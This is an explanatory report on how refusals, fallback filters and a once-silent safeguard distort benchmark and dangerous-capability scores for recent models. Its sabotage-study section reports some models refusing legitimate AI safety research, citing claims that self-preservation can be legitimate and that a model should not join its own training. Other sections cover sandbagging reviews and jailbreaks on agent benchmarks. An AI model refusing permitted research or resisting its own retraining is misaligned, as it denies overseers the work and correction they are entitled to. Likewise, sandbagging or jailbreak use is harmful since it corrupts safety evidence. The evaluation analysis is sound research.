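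### Three scores for the same model

Testers scored Fable 5 in three ways. Some credited it with the fallback answers, some counted every blocked task as a failure, and some counted only the tasks it completed by itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results of each kind.

| Test | Fallback answers included | Blocked tasks counted as failures | Untouched tasks only |
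|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

The first two rows come from Vals AI, a company that tests models mainly on professional tasks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and changing the scoring method moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place, so the filter must have blocked at least 38% of the test. Anthropic had reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, since few people ask about graduate-level science, but the rate in ordinary use was a poor guide to the rate on a specialised test.

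Anthropic measured 94.1% on GPQA Diamond for Mythos 5, so 55.56% was far too low as an estimate of the underlying model's capability and 93.18% was about right. The close match was partly luck, because the test is so easy for current models that Anthropic plans to stop reporting it, and the figures imply that Opus 4.8 got at least 85% of the blocked questions right. A fallback model that is clearly weaker on the blocked tasks pulls the combined score down. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 with fallback and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The filter interrupted 20.9% of trials and removed most of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

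The Vals Index, an average over several tests, fell by only 0.22 points when blocked tasks counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four tests on which fallback mattered most: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro (questions from many academic fields) and MMMU (questions with images). The index gives a fair picture for a company that wants help with contracts or accounts, but a biologist could not have learned from it that the model refused a large part of their field.

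Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and counted the answers Opus 4.8 gave as a fallback when the safety filter blocked a question. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks across the ten tests in the firm's Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, and the combined score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the fallback rate was 9% and the score was 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8's own. If Opus 4.8 does equally well as a fallback and when tested alone, that whole lead comes from the other 91% of questions, on which Fable 5 must have been nearly eight points ahead. Counting fallback answers therefore understates a model's advantage over the fallback model, and does so more as the share of blocked questions grows. Fable 5's results on AA-Omniscience, where the fallback rate was also 9%, also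 partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

Results on Agents' Last Exam can be examined more closely because its testers separated the tasks by which model had done them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks from 55 professional fields, such as compositing a running cheetah into a video of a race. An agent works on a virtual machine with the software a professional would use, and a program grades the files it produces. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On the tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over all tasks, Fable 5 with fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

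The diverted tasks seem to have been about as hard as the rest. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the untouched tasks and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done about as well on the diverted ones. The lower pass rate on those tasks in Fable 5's run more likely reflects the switch to the weaker Opus 4.8. The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit its other figures. If Opus 4.8 had taken over that many, the combined pass rate would have been 21.0%. The reported 22.0% implies a share of about 15%, so the two shares may count different things.

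ProgramBench could not produce a useful score for Fable 5 because the model's cybersecurity classifier blocks the kind of work it tests. Each of the benchmark's 200 tasks gives the model a program compiled into machine code and asks for new source code that behaves the same way. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* includes a chart that puts Fable 5's fallback rate at 100%. A score with fallback would therefore have belonged entirely to Opus 4.8, and counting blocked tasks as failures would have given zero. Because of the blocking, Anthropic published no separate result for Fable 5. Mythos 5 passed 84 to 93% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 79 to 88%, depending on how many rounds of work each had.

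A task's subject was not enough to predict whether the filter would block it. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, tested the model for the software company Endor Labs on 200 tasks that involved fixing real security flaws, and the filter blocked none of them. It had blocked the whole set of tasks on reconstructing a compiled program, which also count as security work.

Fable 5 also has no results on the ARC Prize Foundation's private abstract reasoning questions. Anthropic's new policy was to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation declined to send the questions on those terms.

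### Which biology tasks disappeared

The most detailed account of what the filter removed concerns Fable 5.1, the successor Anthropic released on September 1, 2026. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran the model 10,552 times across its own benchmarks. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one benchmark, TxBench-PP, and none of the long, multi-step tasks.

Refusals depended strongly on the subject. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity or how bacteria resist drugs. It also refused much less obviously dangerous tasks, such as interpreting human gene variants that affect a patient's response to a drug. It never refused tasks about common laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it readily wrote code for cleaning data. Correcting for the missing answers by subject would therefore not work for pathogens, where almost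 no answers remained and positivity failed.

LatchBio did not quantify Fable 5.1's improvement over Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, because too few tasks remained and the attempted ones differed in difficulty. Instead, it described individual tasks. One was to count the large structural changes in a person's genome, but the software included changes as short as 20 DNA letters. Fable 5.1 applied the proper cutoff of 50, and Opus 5 did not. Such examples are decent evidence that the newer model reasons better about some analyses, but LatchBio could draw them only from tasks that the filter did not block.

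The agent software that gives the model its instructions and tools, often called a harness, also changed which tasks were lost. On a benchmark called SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. LatchBio doesn't give a cause. The classifier may be reacting to text that the harness adds, since Anthropic's documentation warns that, for one category of block, the offending words may be in a system prompt or a tool description. A refusal rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and two careful testers using the same questions can find different gaps.

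On the biosecurity tasks, most refusals were almost instant, which suggests a classifier that reads the incoming request. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) of output. In 40% of these later refusals, the model had opened a data file in a format common in biology. Whether the filter blocked these tasks therefore depended on what the model had done and found as well as on the question. Two models could receive the same task and only one trigger the filter because it looked at the data in a different order, a difference that labeling the question beforehand would not capture.

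Anthropic reports that, as of September 2026, it measured few false alarms among its biology blocks. This is compatible with LatchBio's experience if harmless but advanced biology is rare in ordinary traffic and common in LatchBio's benchmarks.

Scores on broad tests again changed little. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting every task where a fallback model helped as a failure lowered the Vals Index from 67.87% to 66.85% and the score on a legal research test from 55.29% to 54.33%. The exception was SRE Bench, where fallback models helped on about three-quarters of the tasks.

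### The safeguard that testers could not see

All of these scores require a list of the blocked tasks, which Fable 5 at first did not provide for requests about building advanced AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original system card passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer requests about work such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a leading model, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It could do this by rewriting the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity, or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and did not mention it in the launch announcement.

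An answer weakened in this way still has text to grade and carries no refusal code or second model's name, so a tester would record it as an ordinary attempt and, if it was wrong, as an ordinary mistake. Understanding AI reports that critics raised this worry about academic benchmarking. The objection is strong because a tester can exclude a visible block, count it as a failure or report it separately, but can do none of these with a block that looks like a lack of ability. The figure of 0.03% of traffic offers little reassurance, because the rate for ordinary sessions predicted the rate on GPQA Diamond so badly. A benchmark of AI engineering tasks might have triggered the safeguard repeatedly.

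Anthropic had separate reasons for the restriction and for the secrecy. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who also cited national security, saying the company did not want adversaries of the United States to use Claude to improve their chips.

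Anthropic justified hiding the safeguard on grounds of speed and precision. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explains that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to build. It says an invisible one can target a narrower set of requests and be released quickly with few false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that automated attacks on a filter try many prompts and use clear refusal notices to learn which ones got through. But honest users need the same notices to report mistakes, and such reports have helped Anthropic make its filters more precise. The essay also asks why, if secrecy works better against attackers, Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater. Anthropic's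 explanation only partly answers this, since a visible filter for AI development could have followed once it was ready.

Anthropic backed down within two days of the release. It apologised, announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and revised the system card on June 11. The change made the filter less precise. One reader of the essay commented that Opus 4.8 had since taken over while they were checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and that they would not have noticed from the quality of the work without the message. This single anecdote suggests that a silent substitution would be hard to detect from the answers alone. Outside testers still depend largely on developers to disclose such measures.

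### Whether an unfiltered score is worth having

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing Fable 5 without its filters would not have settled the matter, because the public cannot use that version. This objection is sound from a customer's point of view. A biologist choosing a model would learn little from Mythos 5's 94.1% if the version on sale refuses their questions.

The unfiltered model still needs to be measured, because some people use it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to organisations that defend critical software and planned to lift the biology filter for selected researchers. The risk assessment also depends on unfiltered scores, because scores with the filter on don't help estimate the danger of someone gaining access to the unfiltered model. In its system card, Anthropic judges that a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of reaching that model's biological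 abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

A change to the safety filter can also make a score out of date, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch, then released it again with a new cybersecurity classifier. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by the AI company Mercor, compares results before and after. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, the score fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Scores for connecting software systems hardly changed (61.3% to 59.3%), but scores for diagnosing faults from a running system's records fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a test of legal, banking and consulting work, the score was almost unchanged (43.6% to 43.3%). Mercor attributes the loss to coding requests that the new classifier sends to Opus 4.8. The uneven pattern fits that explanation, though a count of the diverted tasks would be firmer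 evidence.

What users receive also varies, even on the same day, with how they access the product. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, a person using the app would have seen a score close to 93%, because Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 could not. A developer who called the API without turning on the fallback would have seen 56%, so each score was correct for a different group of users.

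### Testing after Fable

By November 2026, six Claude models had classifiers that could refuse a request: Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For most of them, a developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the subject that triggered the block. Anthropic can change its choice over time, so a tester who wants a repeatable result has to name the fallback models instead. UK AISI's evaluation software now has a setting for this, and it records the refusal with the classifier's category when the original model and all the fallbacks decline.

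Evaluators differ in how much they report about fallback models and blocked questions. Vals AI gave scores with and without fallback help for several of its Fable 5.1 tests, and the number of tasks affected for two of them. Artificial Analysis labels Fable 5's entry "with fallback". *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists that entry at 60 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead that could easily depend on the fallback model's answers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a pass rate of 38.2%, four points above GPT-6 Astra. It lists each entry's agent software, cost and running time, but not how many tasks a filter blocked or another model finished.

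## Does a refused question show that the model could not answer it?

A refused question lowers a model's score on a leaderboard, but it can help the developer in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails such a test looks safer. Developers run these tests before a release to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. If the scores are low enough, a developer can argue that the model lacks the ability and needs fewer safeguards. When refusals count as failures, part of the evidence for that argument comes from questions the model never tried to answer.

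A few refusals can change the conclusion. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and it reports scores of 0.77 and 0.89. If a model would score 0.89 whenever it tried but refused 15% of the time, scoring refusals as zero would bring its average down to 0.76, below the 0.80 threshold.

A refusal is evidence that the model won't help, which is a reason to think it safe only as long as it keeps refusing. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to comply, and someone with ordinary access may find a wording that it accepts. Inability would be a separate reason to think the model safe, and would still apply in both cases, but claiming it requires evidence that the ability is missing.

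Anthropic found a clear case of refusals hiding an ability when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. On three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) scored lower than earlier ones because they refused more often. A snapshot trained without refusals attempted the same tasks and scored highly.

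### Questions refused in one format and answered in another

A small study, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap, question by question, on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, written by experts, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The study gave these questions to two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in two forms, with the four answer options and as open questions.

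To make the open-ended versions, the researchers removed the answer options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. Replies to open-ended questions vary from run to run, so Llama answered each one ten times and Qwen eight times. The researchers then searched the replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". For the multiple-choice version, they counted a refusal whenever the model's most likely next token was not A, B, C or D.

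Llama refused in about 10% of its 36,680 open replies and Qwen in about 1% of its 29,344. In multiple-choice form, both models refused almost no questions, even those they had refused most of the time in open form. Epifantsev and colleagues grouped Llama's questions by how often it had refused them: never, in one to five runs, or in six or more. Llama picked the right option about equally often in all three groups, and refusing a question had no statistically significant correlation with getting it right. In several subject areas, it did as well or better on the questions it refused most. Llama got at least 154 questions right when it saw the options, although it had refused them in most open-form runs.

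Qwen refused far fewer questions, so the evidence for it is weaker. It got 40 questions right and 27 wrong in its refused group, or 60% correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The models' internal activity gives some idea of why the formats differ. At the layer where Llama's refusal direction was clearest, activity on questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with that direction when the questions were open-ended, but less than 0.04 when they were multiple-choice. Harmless control questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so the multiple-choice versions seem to have barely triggered the tendency to refuse. The difference in Qwen had the same sign but was weak and noisy.

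For these two models, a refusal was almost no evidence about whether the model could pick out the right answer. If it were no evidence at all, scoring only the answered questions would give a fair estimate of what the model knows. If a model refused 10% of questions and got 60% of the rest right, counting refusals as failures would lower its score to 54%.

The reverse mistake is to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of how a model's safety training would hold up in use. Llama's WMDP score reflects knowledge that the model often declines to state when asked the same thing in an open question. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores together with results from open questions.

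The study's models are far behind the leading ones, so the pattern may not carry over. In a larger model, the most detailed questions might be both the hardest and the most likely to look dangerous, and refusals would then be a sign of difficulty. The lack of a significant correlation also doesn't rule out a small difference, especially for Qwen.

Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. A model that sees four options can eliminate the implausible ones or exploit clues in the wording, and Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier research in which models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Their own study measured whether the models refused the open questions but did not check whether the open answers were right. Even a model that could state every fact in WMDP might be little help with a real project, where someone has to plan many steps, carry them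 out and notice what went wrong. The study did not test whether the models could help with such work.

### From "insufficient information" to open tasks

LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of practical biology, also used multiple choice, but models could decline any question by choosing an extra option, which stated that there was insufficient information to answer. The benchmark reported coverage, overall accuracy and selective accuracy, which it called precision. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper about a tool that searches the life-science literature for AI agents, gives these figures for human experts, two models from 2024 and one more recent model.

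| | Human experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols: coverage | 91.0% | 73.0% | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| precision | 87.0% | 66.0% | 55.3% | 74.3% |
| accuracy | 79.0% | 48.0% | 52.8% | 69.4% |
| Biological databases: coverage | 86.6% | 25.4% | 46.7% | 74.2% |
| precision | 86.3% | 50.6% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| accuracy | 74.8% | 12.8% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

On the protocol questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher precision than GPT-4o but lower accuracy. On the database questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy was nearly three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, although each model was right on about half of the questions it answered. The whole difference in accuracy comes from GPT-5.4 answering more questions. Either GPT-5.4 knew more of the answers or Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped many questions it would have got right, and we can't tell from these figures which is true. Between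 OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, at least two-thirds of the rise in accuracy on the database questions came from answering more of them.

Anyone who cited 12.8% in 2024 as proof that a model couldn't use biological databases would have been relying mostly on questions the model had not attempted. Readers could see this from the coverage figure, but they couldn't see why the model had declined, because the same option covered both being unsure and being unwilling to answer. Uncertainty is the more likely reason here, because the questions required looking up specific database entries and models at the time had little access to search tools.

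Newer biology tests have mostly dropped the option. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiple-choice format of the original LAB-Bench as a concession to easier grading. The new test has more than 1,900 tasks. Nearly all of them require the model to write its own answer or design, and for some, a program checks the design by simulating the experiment. Models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new test than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench.

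The main score is now accuracy alone, and accuracy can be low for reasons unrelated to biology. Laurent and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 Pro could not accept the necessary file types through OpenAI's programming interface, which artificially lowered its score on tasks that came with files. A refusal would lower the score in the same way. This is a practical concern for newer models, since LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 often refused fairly ordinary biology.

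Developers' own tests for dangerous biology have also moved towards longer tasks. Only one of Anthropic's automated tests on Opus 4.8 was multiple-choice, a set of virology questions with images. The others required the model to carry out multi-step virology tasks, design genetic sequences or predict how altered viral shells would behave. These tests avoid WMDP's weakness because the model has to produce something. But a model that writes freely can also refuse, so refusals are a bigger problem in these otherwise more informative tests.

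### Taking refusals out of the test

Developers usually address this problem by testing a helpful-only version, which they train to comply with requests that the ordinary model would refuse. Anthropic says some of its biology tests are "prone to refusal-based underperformance" on the ordinary model, so it runs those on a helpful-only version. Its tests of AI research ability and its test on viral shells seldom trigger refusals, so it can run them on the ordinary model.

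Testers can also avoid refusals through their choice of test. The viral shells in this test matter for medical treatments, and predicting their behaviour looks like normal research. Anthropic groups the test with those relevant to new biological weapons, but describes it only as an early, "necessary but insufficient" indicator of whether a model can predict the properties of new viral shells. A task harmless enough for the model to accept is also a less direct measure of the danger that concerns the tester.

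For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several ordinary and helpful-only snapshots and used the highest score. This rule is cautious because scores vary by chance, so the highest of several tends to be a little too high. One snapshot's refusals also don't lower the result if another snapshot makes a proper attempt. If every ordinary snapshot refuses, the score has to come from a helpful-only one.

Outside testers depend on the developer for this kind of access. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it has external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and the card states which of these each test used. Biologists vetted by Anthropic can get Mythos 5.1 with relaxed life-science safeguards, but this changes the safeguards around the model and does not give them a helpful-only version.

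A test that asks a model to run a manipulative online influence campaign by itself shows why it helps to measure willingness and ability separately. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, and Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was still well below the ability needed to run such a campaign. Only the helpful-only result supports a claim that Opus 5 couldn't do it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered that result inconclusive because the test no longer separates strong models well and the people being manipulated are simulated.

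### Reading the transcripts

Even a helpful-only version may hold back, so Anthropic also reviewed transcripts of its dangerous-capability tests on Opus 4.6. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from tests of the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Where a test had run on a helpful-only version, the sample came only from that version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the tested model had considered these. A researcher checked the grader's response whenever it scored a transcript above zero for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or at least 3 out of 10 for any other concern. The review found no explicit sandbagging.

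If the grader, Sonnet 4.5, were certain to catch every case, finding none in a simple random sample of 1,000 would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But nobody knows how many cases it would miss, and the sample mixes several versions of the model. Anthropic also did not report how many ordinary refusals the grader found, and readers need that figure to judge how much refusals lowered the scores.

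Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model got worse during training. Among roughly 200 tasks, it found eight where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile result beat a later snapshot's 70th-percentile result. Five of the eight concerned weapons, including the three on which later snapshots refused. Refusals were rare on the other two weapons tasks, and Anthropic had no clear explanation for the decline, although a brief investigation suggested harmless variation in behaviour. The remaining three were two AI research tests on which even the weakest snapshot did well, and a cybersecurity test affected by a quirk in how the model handled shorter contexts.

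This method can find refusals that increase over training. It would miss a task that every snapshot refused equally often, because the score would be low from the start and never drop. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could also "easily go undetected" if the model never wrote down its intention.

Researchers also looked for hidden ability by dampening the internal activity associated with refusal while Opus 4.6 answered LAB-Bench questions about protocols and DNA cloning. Its scores did not change significantly, so refusals were probably not lowering them. The test covered only two sets of fairly ordinary biology questions, which may have prompted little refusal to begin with.

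The review for Opus 4.8 was slightly smaller, at 780 transcripts, and focused more on the tests where refusals were likely. Anthropic took 500 transcripts from biology tests on the helpful-only version, 240 from AI research tests, and all 40 from the test on viral shells. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, graded them. Researchers checked five transcripts that it flagged, all from one biology task. In four, the model was weighing conflicting requirements in the task, and in the fifth it filled a file with hundreds of copies of one line of code before correcting itself. None showed clear signs of sandbagging. Because most of the 780 transcripts came from the helpful-only version, the review also helped check that removing the refusals had worked.

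The same system card reports a low score that came from neither refusal nor inability. On a test of whether a model can get DNA orders past safety screening, Mythos Preview failed for all ten pathogens, while Opus 4.8, a weaker model overall, succeeded for seven. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach and the automatic grader wrongly penalised it. Looking for refusals and removing them would not have revealed or corrected this problem.

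### Is the helpful-only version still the same model?

One objection is that a score from a helpful-only model, which is trained without refusals, is not strictly a measurement of the released model, because the weights differ and the skills may differ too. Anthropic observed that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 were better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Its February 2026 risk report also includes a separate alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, which suggests that the company does not assume the two versions behave alike.

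The objection that removing refusals changes the model doesn't apply when a tester only switches off an external filter. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the same model is being tested with or without the filter. Refusals that come from the model's own training are hard to remove without retraining the model or changing it in some other way.

How much the change matters depends on the score. A high score from the helpful-only version is hard to dismiss. Training a model to comply is unlikely to teach it much virology, so most of the knowledge was presumably there already, and someone who got round the refusals or stole the weights could use it. The WMDP study fits this view, since Llama showed the knowledge behind many of its refusals without any retraining. Knowing that the ability is accessible is also enough for a safety decision, even if the released model would score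 slightly differently.

A low score is weaker evidence, because the retraining may have damaged some skills or the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability. Testers can check for damage by giving both versions harmless questions from the same field, which neither refuses. If both versions do equally well, a low score on the dangerous questions is easier to believe.

Related harmless tests can also help compare models. Anthropic judged the biological risk from Opus 4.8 to be comparable to or somewhat lower than that from Mythos Preview, partly because Opus 4.8 did better on only one of nine general life-science tests, tied on another and did worse on seven. If a model scored low on dangerous biology but very high on ordinary biology, the gap would need explaining. But harmless questions can't reveal a loss of skill that affects only the dangerous topics, so a low helpful-only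 score still leaves some doubt about what the released model could do.

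## How can refusals make a model look safer than it is?

Developers test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They check whether it helps with a crime when asked, lies when a lie would be convenient, or secretly sabotages work it objects to. These tests usually count a refusal as good behaviour because refusing causes no harm. But a low harm score that comes from refusals will stay low only if the model keeps refusing.

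The share of requests that get a harmful answer is the share the model answers times the share of those answers that are harmful. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the dangerous requests in a test, and 10% of its answers are harmful. Then 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of requests get a harmful answer. In real use, people rephrase their requests, insist, or split a task into innocent-looking pieces, and the refusal rate might fall to 20%. If 10% of answers are still harmful, 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% of requests get a harmful answer, four times the test result.

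Even 8% is too low if the requests that the model refused in the test were the worst ones. Those requests make up 60% of the total. If the model now answers them, a fraction *h* of those answers is harmful, and it handles the other requests as before, the share of all requests that get a harmful answer is 0.02 + 0.60*h*. This is 8% when *h* is 10%, but 26% when *h* is 40%. If the model had mostly refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, *h* could be close to zero and the total would hardly change. *h* can't be estimated from the test results, because the model didn't answer those requests in the test.

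Much of what safety benchmarks measure is how readily a model refuses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context.

### Agents that refuse and agents that fail

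*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents will carry out crimes, and reports refusals and harm separately. It has 110 malicious tasks, expanded to 440 by varying the wording. In one, the agent has to find a seller of fake passports, read the seller's page and email an order, all with simulated tools. The harm score is the average share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets. Each task also has a harmless version, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport, which shows how capable the agent is when it has no reason to refuse.

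| | Harm score | Refused | Harm score on tasks not refused | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbroken | 68.7% | 16.7% | 81.9% | – |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.4% | 75.5% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 69.5% | 64.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low harm score came from refusing. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a jailbreak (a standard block of text designed to get round refusals), the score rose fivefold. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that operate websites, attributes the same model's low completion rate on harmful tasks partly to its refusal of 57.6% of them.

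Gemini 1.0 Pro had an even lower harm score, partly because it was bad at the tasks, including the harmless versions. Its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused slightly more often but had twice the harm score. An API error removed about 16% of the tasks for both models. When a low harm score comes from incompetence, the next model can therefore score higher even if it refuses just as often.

Ranking models by their harm score on the tasks they did not refuse would be a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rank as more harmful than Mistral Large 2, whose overall harm score was six times as high. The score is also unstable for a model that refuses often, because it is based on so few tasks. On a second, private set of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall harm score was about the same, at 12.0%, but its score on non-refused tasks was 37.4%, down from 91.0%. Each of these percentages comes from fewer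 than 40 tasks, many of them variants of one another. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a later study of agents, reports a 100% harm rate for the small model Mistral-7B when it acted on a harmful request, but there were only 23 such cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 85.7% to 100%.

Counting a refusal as harmless can also be wrong for agents. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), AgentHarm marks a task as refused if the agent refuses at any point, even after it has used several tools. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used an API setting that pushes a model to call a tool, Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate barely changed, from 85.2% to 84.5%, but its harm score doubled from 14.4% to 29.5%. Tasks without a refusal account for only 13 of those 29.5 points, so more than half of the harm score came from tasks marked as refused. Some of that is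 probably partial credit for harmless first steps such as a web search.

A model's refusal rate can also differ between chat and agent use. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of requests in a chat-only version of the test but only 50.0% of similar requests as an agent. A developer who measured refusals only in chat would have expected the agent to comply with about 27% of requests, rather than 50%. All these results come from 2024 models, and current agents would probably complete more of the tasks they attempt.

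### No sabotage found, but many tasks declined

Refusals are harder to interpret when a test looks for behaviour that a model would try to hide. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 sabotage research on AI safety.

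The researchers put each model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant, with tools copied from Claude Code. A second model, the evaluator, played the user and invented the tools' output. The evaluator was Sonnet 4.5, running on a modified version of Petri, an open-source program for automated tests of this kind.

Each scenario combined four features:

- the aim of the research
- the work requested, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
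- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

Some aims were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematical ability, while others were likely to provoke objections, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or report suspected wrongdoing. In every scenario, the tested model had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose.

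The study found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. In most of the reviewed runs, the model had given a reasonable justification for less-than-ideal work.

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to do the work. The study shows their refusal rates only in charts. Both refused research with the more provocative aims much more often than ordinary research, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less. Overall, refusal rates were no different when the research would change the tested model itself. The two models' stated reasons included claims that self-preservation can be legitimate, that a model should not take part in its own training, and that changes to a released model need human approval. The Opus snapshot refused slightly less often when it could reason first.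 Its reasoning sometimes raised the option of refusing and then concluded that the model was overthinking the task.

These refusals weaken the finding of no sabotage in two ways. The simpler one is that they reduce the number of attempts. If a model attempted 300 independent scenarios and sabotaged none, the true rate per scenario would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If it had refused 180 of them, only 120 attempts would remain, and the rate of sabotage among attempted tasks could be as high as 2.5%.

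Refusals also skew which tasks get measured. A model that objects to a task can refuse openly, do the task properly or sabotage it. The tasks it refuses are probably the ones it objects to most, which are also the ones it would have the strongest motive to sabotage. The study is therefore decent evidence that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus snapshot don't sabotage research when they are free to refuse. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if a developer trained them to stop refusing, which a company that wants a useful research assistant has good reason to do. The results for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 are more direct, since those models attempted most of the tasks, although the institute could not read GPT-5's full reasoning.

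Open refusal is still much better than sabotage, because the people in charge can see the objection and respond to it, whereas they might never discover a deliberately weakened experiment.

### Three ways to count the same conversation

The evaluator in this study could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, often after the tested model had refused or said that it might be in a test, so one scenario could have several branches. If a model refuses on the first two branches and does the task on the third and last, its refusal rate is 0% if only the last branch counts, 100% if a refusal on any branch counts, and 67% if the branches are averaged.

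For sabotage, Souly and colleagues counted a flag on any branch, the strictest choice. To compare their software with the original Petri, they used the last branch, because they wanted to know whether the evaluator could find an approach that didn't make the model suspicious. Mentions of testing were less common on the last branch, as one would expect if the evaluator rewinds whenever the model becomes suspicious.

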